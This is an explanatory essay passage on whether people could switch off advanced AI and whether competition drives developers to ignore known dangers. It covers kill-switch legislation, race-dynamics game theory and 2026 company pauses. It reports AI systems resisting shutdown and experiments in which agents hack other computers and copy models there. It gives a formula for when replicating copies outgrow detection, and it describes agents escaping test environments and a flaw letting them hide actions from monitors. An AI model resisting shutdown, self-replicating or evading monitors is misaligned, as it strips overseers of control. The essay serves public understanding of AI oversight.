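Clear instructions are easy to give, and the evidence suggests that they prevent most of the resistance seen so far. This is good news for anyone running current systems, but it is less reassuring about a misaligned system, which might understand an instruction and still not follow it.

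Even a low rate could matter when a company runs many copies of a model. Suppose it orders 100 copies to shut down, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of resisting. The chance that at least one resists is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

That copy would do no harm if it only went on solving mathematics problems. But if it had access to the company's servers and could start new copies, the company would have to find it and stop it without relying on its cooperation.

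## Whether people could switch off systems in wide use

People may find an AI system hard to stop even if it never resists. A popular model runs on thousands of machines with different owners, and each owner may have reasons to keep the model running. The difficulty depends on how much people need to stop, from a single agent to all advanced AI.

### One running agent

An agent consists of a model, which usually runs in a data centre, and an ordinary program that connects the model to its tools. Stopping either part stops the agent. The person who started it can close the program, and the company that hosts the model can cut off the account. Either step takes seconds or minutes and interrupts little besides the agent's task. In 2026, OpenAI took longer to understand what its agents were doing than to stop them.

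An AI agent can start other programs that keep running after the agent itself is shut down. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* adds that a remote switch is harder to provide when the AI runs on a customer's own equipment. Someone elsewhere must be able to send the shutdown command, and the customer must not have disabled the switch.

### One model at one company

A developer's executives can stop a model entirely only by shutting down every service that uses it. Steve Newman, a software engineer, described how this would work for OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*. Staff would have to turn off ChatGPT, several interfaces that connected other companies' programs to the model, and the versions that customers had adapted, which might mean dozens of separate systems in data centres around the world. Microsoft also ran GPT-4, so it would have to act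 too. Both companies probably also had experimental copies that nobody had listed.

A model can also come back by accident. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because Twitter users had taught it to write offensive messages. A week later, Microsoft unintentionally put it online again during testing.

A company can switch off a leading model, as Anthropic did in mid-2026. The US government feared that attackers would use the company's Mythos and Fable models to break into computer systems, so it ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Mondaq, Anthropic could not separate American users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone. British customers lost access without warning.

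This is good evidence that a government can get a widely available model switched off. Stopping a model is more disruptive once people depend on it, though, and this case was easier than some because these were Anthropic's latest models and customers had had little time to build their work around them.

### Why people hesitate to press the button

Newman mainly worries that whoever holds an emergency button will not want to press it. He wrote shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then took him back under pressure. Altman's departure had threatened a share sale that was about to bring senior employees millions of dollars each and reportedly valued the company at $86 billion.

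In Newman's account, pressing the button immediately hurts particular people, many of them colleagues of the person who presses it. The benefit is an averted disaster, which nobody can see. If NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, no explosion would have proved the warnings about cold weather right.

People can also easily justify waiting a little longer for better evidence. In 2005, the mayor of New Orleans resisted calls for a compulsory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and more than 70,000 people did not get out. Newman expects that the decision about an AI system will also come late and in a hurry.

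A developer can have a financial incentive to leave a dangerous model on even if everyone calculates the risks correctly. Suppose that switching off a model would cost its developer $1 billion, and that leaving it on carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the developer ought to switch it off. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss from the disaster is only $0.5 billion, and its shareholders do better if it leaves the model on.

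A reader of Newman's post drew the opposite lesson from the Altman affair. The board did fire him, and people turned against it only when it gave no convincing reason. On this view, a shutdown would last if those who ordered it could explain why. The objection to the analogy is fair, but the evidence against an AI system may be technical and ambiguous, as it was in most of the incidents of 2026.

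Newman proposes giving the shutdown button to an independent official, like the range safety officer who decides whether to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. He also wants clear criteria for pressing it and regular rehearsals. Even with these measures, he considers shutdown "an extremely questionable safety plan".

### Copies in other people's hands

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and a suitable computer can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and thieves might steal others. The developer can then shut down its own service but cannot recall the copies. Whoever controls the computer running a copy decides whether to switch it off. Finding every copy could take weeks, and some might never be found. Blocking an openly released model would also stop many people from using it for ordinary work.

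Copies might also spread without human help. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether agents could break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The team works at Palisade Research, which also ran the shutdown experiments with mathematics problems. These are some of its results:

| Model | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
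|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open weights) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model's. The Qwen models copied themselves. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction.

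The rise within one year is striking, but the test was much easier than real life. Air and colleagues built the target computers, gave each one a simple weakness and no defences, and told the agents where to find them. Every target also had the expensive chips that the copy needed. Few computers on the internet have such chips, and the team thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding computers with them that an agent could break into.

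The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes results from simplified tests of self-replication. According to Air and colleagues' summary, models' scores rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but no model tried to copy itself spontaneously. The institute's RepliBench tests measure the separate skills a model would need to replicate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The institute says that a model that cannot do all these tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but it does not claim that a model that can do them all would succeed.

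*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". It weighs two studies from 2025 with conflicting findings, and notes that neither showed a model replicating for long while it also had to acquire resources and avoid detection. Palisade's experiment also tested breaking into computers, but not avoiding detection or acquiring resources. The evidence therefore supports the claim that current models can copy a model to a weakly defended computer when told to, but it does not show that they could keep a population of copies running while people tried to remove it.

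Whether such a population would grow depends on two rates. Let s be the average number of new copies that each copy makes in an hour, and d the share of copies that people find and stop in an hour. The number of copies grows if

(1 + s)(1 − d) > 1, which means s > d / (1 − d).

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for an organisation to detect an intruder. If people stopped half of the copies within ten days, they would be stopping about 0.3 per cent each hour, and the population would grow as long as each copy made at least one more every two weeks. If defenders knew what to look for and stopped half of the copies every hour, each copy would have to make more than one an hour. In the experiment, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes on an easy target. A fast, coordinated defence would therefore probably contain current models, while detection at the usual pace might not. Growth would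 also end when the copies ran out of suitable computers.

### Six things that make a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked Oliver Sourbut, a researcher on AI risk, whether people could simply unplug a dangerous system. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, he answers by listing six properties that make any system hard to stop. The table gives an everyday example of each.

| Property | How it hinders shutdown | Example |
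|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system becomes powerful before people can react | A flash flood |
| Imperceptibility | People don't see its power or its harmful effects until late | A meteorite that no telescope has picked up |
| Robustness | No single failure stops it | A website with spare servers in several cities |
| Dependence | Removing it harms people who rely on it, so they defend it | A bank that is too big to fail |
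| Defence | It can strike back, or deter people from trying | A state with nuclear weapons |
| Expansionism | It grows or copies itself faster than people remove it | An invasive species |

Sourbut argues that a system with enough of any one of these properties can be very hard to unplug. Developers have commercial reasons to build in some of them, because customers want a service that responds quickly, survives power cuts and becomes part of their daily work. He thinks imperceptibility, defence and expansionism are more likely to come from mistakes, malice or the system itself. In the near term, he expects much of the opposition to shutdown to come from people who are attached to an AI companion or worry about its welfare.

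The list doesn't measure how serious the obstacles are, and some are less serious than they look. A website's owner can close it in an afternoon, even if engineers have made it robust against accidents. Anthropic disabled its models even though they presumably had plenty of spare servers. Robustness matters most when the copies have many owners, or when no owner knows about them.

### All advanced AI

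No single switch turns off all advanced AI. If the American and Chinese governments both wanted to stop it, they could order developers to close their services and order data centres to cut the power. The largest sites might shut down within days, though no government has tried this. Every business and public service that used the models would have to manage without them.

Switching systems off would be harder in an unplanned emergency. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on the answer.

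Michael Vermeer, whose team at RAND had studied whether AI could cause extinction, also looked at what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a catastrophically dangerous AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three kinds of response, the last of which has two versions:

| Option | Expected effect on the AI | Side effects |
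|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics and power grids | Very uncertain, since buildings shield much of the equipment inside | Widespread loss of power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutdown of the global internet | Slower spread and poorer coordination between copies, but no removal | Severe disruption to finance, infrastructure and public safety |
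| "Digital vermin", programs that copy themselves and use up computing power | The AI might run short of computing power | The programs might be hard to remove afterwards |
| "Hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes the rogue system | Possibly the most precise option, but nobody has built one | People might lose control of the second AI too |

The first option would need many weapons. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look like a first strike. And if the AI survived on shielded equipment or restored itself from backups, people would have crippled the computers and power supplies they needed to fight it.

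The internet has few central points that anyone could switch off. One way to shut it down would be to have the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but many of them are outside the United States. Another would be to shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this might be more practical. However, stored copies of the addresses would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

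He thinks physically disconnecting the whole internet is impossible on any useful timescale. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and about 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. People would then have to organise to remove the AI without using the internet.

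Hunter/killer AI would have one advantage over a rogue system, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue system had to find its own computing power. But the independence it would need to defeat the rogue system might make it impossible to control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably. He recommends that governments plan joint responses before a crisis and focus mainly on preventing one.

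His study is preliminary and deals only with the worst case. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better whenever people knew where the AI was running. The study is therefore a strong reason not to wait until a dangerous system has spread everywhere, but only weak evidence that people couldn't stop it earlier.

### A legal power to order a shutdown

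Governments are considering laws that would make earlier action easier. The main proposal in the United States is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut down their systems. Unlike Senator John Kennedy's bill, it would also let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. The House bill was still in committee in late November.

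The House bill applies to companies that meet two thresholds. The company must have developed the system with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems that a company provides only for personal, academic or non-commercial use do not count. Read strictly, the revenue test might exclude a new model in its first year on sale, though the department could address this when it updates the definitions.

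The secretary could issue an order only after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. The incident need not have hurt anyone. Covered incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

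A draft dated 13 July sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The department issues its rules | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| A company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| A company confirms that it has carried out an order | As soon as practicable |
| A company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The secretary replies | 5 days after the request, with silence counting as a refusal |
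| A company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

Fifteen days is slow compared with the Hugging Face attack, which lasted three days. The penalty for breaking the law would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the larger fine and still have money left over. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

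The bill might not have covered the attack that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names as one of the problems the bill addresses. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

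A court might still decide that the bill applied, because its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs when they entered another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that the test was still running, and that "other structured testing" doesn't require a controlled environment. Congress could resolve this by amending the bill to cover internal models and any test whose effects reach outsiders. As drafted, the bill also does little about copies of a model that other people hold. A thief would not meet the revenue test, and a developer that had published its weights could shut down only its own service.

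Lawyers have raised a different concern. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when this would be justified. The House bill specifies who would give the order, but it defines the grounds for one broadly. Agents often do things that their developers did not intend, so a hostile secretary could probably find a covered incident at almost any large AI company. The company would have to obey before a judge heard its case, and its first appeal would go to the official who had issued the order. A president could use this power to punish a critic or favour a competitor.

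The bill has some safeguards. An order must be proportionate to the incident, and the secretary must explain it to Congress. The bill also asks the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and to consider milder steps first, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version. But company information submitted under the law would be exempt from freedom of information requests, which would make abuse harder for the public to detect.

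The best reply to these objections is that the government already has a cruder form of this power. The order to Anthropic relied on export law, a use that Lieu's office calls awkward. Mondaq describes the legal grounds for such shutdowns as "muddled and fragmented", and warns that they leave other countries exposed to decisions made in Washington. A statute that defined the incidents, required a report to Congress and allowed challenges in court could restrain officials more than improvised orders do, but it would need faster review by a judge to do this well.

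### Why hardware favours the sceptic

The sceptic's strongest argument is that AI systems depend on physical equipment. The most capable models may need specialised data-centre equipment, which relatively few companies own. It uses a great deal of electricity, and people have to cool, repair and replace it. A stolen copy of a model would have to run on somebody's hardware, and the owner might notice the bill or the missing capacity. Governments could also track advanced chips, much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. A system that drove out the people who maintained its machines would eventually stop working, unless it could maintain them itself.

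The companies' record supports this argument too. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all stopped their systems, and nobody has yet tried and failed to switch off a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that when models in laboratories show behaviour relevant to loss of control, they usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

Worried observers reply that the hardware requirement is falling. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single chip that costs $1–2 an hour to rent, and matched GPT-5.4's success rate. Sceptics can answer that a model small enough to hide is much weaker than the best models, which a takeover would need. This is a good answer while the gap stays wide and defenders have the stronger models. It becomes less reassuring as small models improve, because a hidden copy would only have to survive until it could obtain better hardware or a better model.

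The physical argument is most convincing for a frontier model that runs only in data centres its developer controls. The developer could probably stop the model within hours, but would risk losing customers to competitors that kept theirs running.

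## Whether competition overrides a known danger

A company that delays or withdraws a dangerous model gives its rivals time to overtake it. Researchers call the resulting pressure on developers or states to cut back on safety "race dynamics". People who fear a takeover rely heavily on this idea because it explains how competitors can all know about a danger, and even agree on how large it is, and still take the risk.

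### Two firms and a prize

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can either be careful or cut safety to move faster. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 2 per cent. If one cuts safety, it wins 80 per cent of the time, but the risk rises to 10 per cent. If both do, each wins half the time and the risk is 20 per cent. A disaster destroys the prize, so a firm that cuts safety while its rival is careful can expect

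0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72.

The numbers are illustrative. The table gives the expected payoffs if the firms lose only the prize in a disaster, and if each firm also loses 500.

| Choices | Risk of disaster | Payoffs if only the prize is at stake | Payoffs if a disaster also costs each firm 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 2% | 49 each | 39 each |
| One cuts safety | 10% | 72 for the firm that cuts, 18 for the careful one | 22 for the firm that cuts, −32 for the careful one |
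| Both cut safety | 20% | 40 each | −60 each |

When only the prize is at stake, a firm with a careful rival gets 72 by cutting safety and 49 by being careful. If the rival cuts safety, the firm gets 40 by doing the same and 18 by being careful. So both cut safety and get 40, although each would get 49 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms already know the exact risk, so further warnings would not change what they do.

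The extra loss of 500 reverses the result, so each firm now does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Each pair of choices carries the same chance of disaster as before, but the firms now count the disaster as their own loss. Awareness helps if it causes this change, for example by convincing executives that they would lose their company and their freedom in a takeover, or by leading voters to demand laws that make companies pay for the harm they do.

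In this example, though, the loss must exceed 287.5, almost three times the prize, before being careful is the better choice against any rival. Damages alone may not be enough, since a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

A firm can also go wrong by being too optimistic. Even with the extra loss of 500, a firm with a careful rival will cut safety if it believes this raises the risk of disaster to 5 per cent instead of 10. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The most optimistic competitor may then set the pace for the others.

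### More teams and more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends this reasoning to any number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In its model, each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. The AI then succeeds with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

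Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than taking risks.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε. The gain and the cost balance when

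se/μ = 1/n, which means s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Below that threshold, adding teams lowers the level of safety they choose, because each team becomes less likely to win and so has less to lose by skimping on safety.

For μ = 2 and e = 1, the model gives these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
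| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capability increases the risk because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but it is only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team could gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

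Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects. Cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk for two teams with full knowledge from 42 to 23 per cent. Merging teams also usually lowers the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, having more teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

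Sharing the prize would also reduce the incentive to gamble. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study promises by AI companies to share extremely large profits. In the two-firm example, suppose the winner gave half the prize to the loser. Each firm would then get 49 if both were careful, 45 if one cut safety and 40 if both did, so both would be careful even without the extra loss of 500.

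In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing who is ahead increases the danger. This is awkward for the argument that public awareness would prevent a takeover, since AI companies constantly publish their models' test scores. But people can know about a danger without knowing who is ahead. Openness may also help companies keep an agreement. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan (2026) summarises in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety only once and make no agreements, so openness can't help them in this way.

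The model also leaves out other factors. Armstrong and colleagues mention that real teams might differ in their enmity toward each other, have uncertain information about their rivals, or doubt how safe their own work is. A reader in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, objected that developers may need some safety just to make AI that works, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The objection is fair for everyday faults, because customers prefer reliable AI. It is less convincing for safeguards against a takeover, which may slow a product down without making it more useful to the buyer.

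The assumption of a single winner is also doubtful, because several AI companies already earn money. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race that still has a finishing line but is divided into many rounds. In this model, developers that ignore safety procedures avoid the expense of following them and move faster.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on their opponent's earlier moves and their own position in the race. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and differences in general appetite for risk did not fully explain the results. This supports these models' prediction that weak teams gamble, although a game in a study has much lower stakes than a decision about a real AI system.

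### How much of the speed comes from the contest

AI companies might go too fast because each wants to win, or because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to separate these causes. In Gan's main scenario, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and run a 4.1 per cent risk.

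The common rule is the one that would be best for the companies themselves, ignoring the harm to everyone else. So in this scenario the companies race at a speed that is bad even for them. Removing the contest while leaving the shared danger closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk. Removing the contest after the shared danger closes less of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 65 per cent.

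These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He then adjusted the strength of the contest until companies would choose to race that fast, so the model can show how strong the contest would have to be, but not that it is that strong.

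In Gan's model, one careful company achieves much less than a rule for all companies would, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House accord does not slow the race at all in the model, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies would publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever was published.

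### When the rivals are states

Political leaders would lose power in a takeover, so their position is closer to the version of the example with the extra loss of 500, where both sides are careful. But states may also fear each other.

Suppose each of two states counts its rival's victory as a further loss of 100. If the rival is careful, being careful is now worth −10 and cutting safety is worth 4. If the rival cuts safety, the values are −104 and −100. Both states therefore cut safety, even though each considers the disaster five times as bad as its rival's victory. They end up with −100 each, when they could have had −10 each if both had been careful.

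The case for treating AI as a winner-take-all race is that a lead might become permanent. If AI can improve itself, a country a few months ahead could get much further ahead, and then use its advantage in war or espionage. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He estimates that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead if it alone paused for a long time.

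*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it. It argues that states may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race. In the example, a state that takes its rival's choice as given does better by cutting safety. But if its rival will copy its choice, being careful leads to −10 and cutting safety leads to −100, so the state should be careful.

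A lead may also be worth less than it seems. Rivals can catch up or steal a model's weights, and a state that built a misaligned superintelligence would not have won anything, because the AI would be in control. These are good objections, but if AI could improve itself very quickly, rivals would have no time to catch up. So the disagreement is partly about how fast AI will improve near the end of the race.

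Rivalry can also make the danger harder for the public to see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. It warns that officials might accept a greater than 10 per cent risk of losing control if they thought falling behind was unacceptable.

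Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei thinks that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable and that AI can be built safely. If Lifland is right about how long safety research will take, a slowdown by American companies alone will not be enough, and the talks with China have so far set no limits.

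### Pledges and pauses in 2026

The companies' conduct provides evidence on both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. The change is strong evidence of competitive pressure because Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about safety, yet decided it could not promise to stop alone.

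In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

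Yet companies did stop some of their work:

| Company | What it held back | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | To secure its research environments and extend monitoring |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | To improve alignment and security |
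| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic | Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model | November to at least January | To protect the model's weights and improve alignment |

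PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI's August measures also left its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted that run on 28 August. Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Reuters reported the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

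These cases refute the claim that competition always overrides safety. OpenAI gave up a planned release, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that it also put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it worked on safety.

But most of the pauses followed incidents or failed tests that could have hurt the company directly. A developer whose agents break into other firms can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so self-interest alone gives it a reason to stop. Companies may be less likely to stop because of a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that one might, since the company says no incident prompted it.

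The pauses were also short. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training. The main lasting change is that the models now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

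The public learned on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed frontier AI training three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems during an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

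### The September calls to slow down

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies, but that agreement might be difficult. Amodei published an essay the next day. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

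Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for now supporting a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of AI agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing power. He wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the danger from the weaker models of that time, but that an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

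Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. At this stage, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators and did not promise to go slower than its rivals. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need the government's help.

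A comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) helps explain why a worried company would keep going. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well if it builds powerful AI first, but a 60 per cent chance if someone else does. In a race between three equally matched companies, the overall chance is about 67 per cent if Anthropic competes and 60 per cent if it drops out, so it should compete.

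This reasoning is weak because every company can apply it to itself. It also leaves out the effect of adding a competitor. If Anthropic's presence makes every company hurry, and this lowers each one's chance of a good outcome by more than about 7 percentage points, the world would be safer without Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem when he says that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

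Amodei answers that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies often then become interested in the same practices. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators is an example. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that Anthropic also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own safety standards are far too low. It adds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. So companies may match a rival's safety promise without fully keeping it.

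### From October to December

In October and November, the companies went further in their calls for regulation while continuing to sell new models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and went public ten days later. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had previously raised in an initial public offering. Anthropic now also answers to shareholders who may want faster growth.

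On 30 November Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and related work, and was moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also began a trial in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research during the wait.

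Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because six weeks is a long time to postpone a product, but Anthropic's smaller research projects continue in the meantime, which keeps much of the progress going.

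The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout AI's takeover of AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a short pause in training does little if AI keeps speeding up the rest of the research.

Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. Even this sceptical writer believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the document it filed before selling shares, where false statements carry legal penalties. Anthropic's share price rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but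 index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

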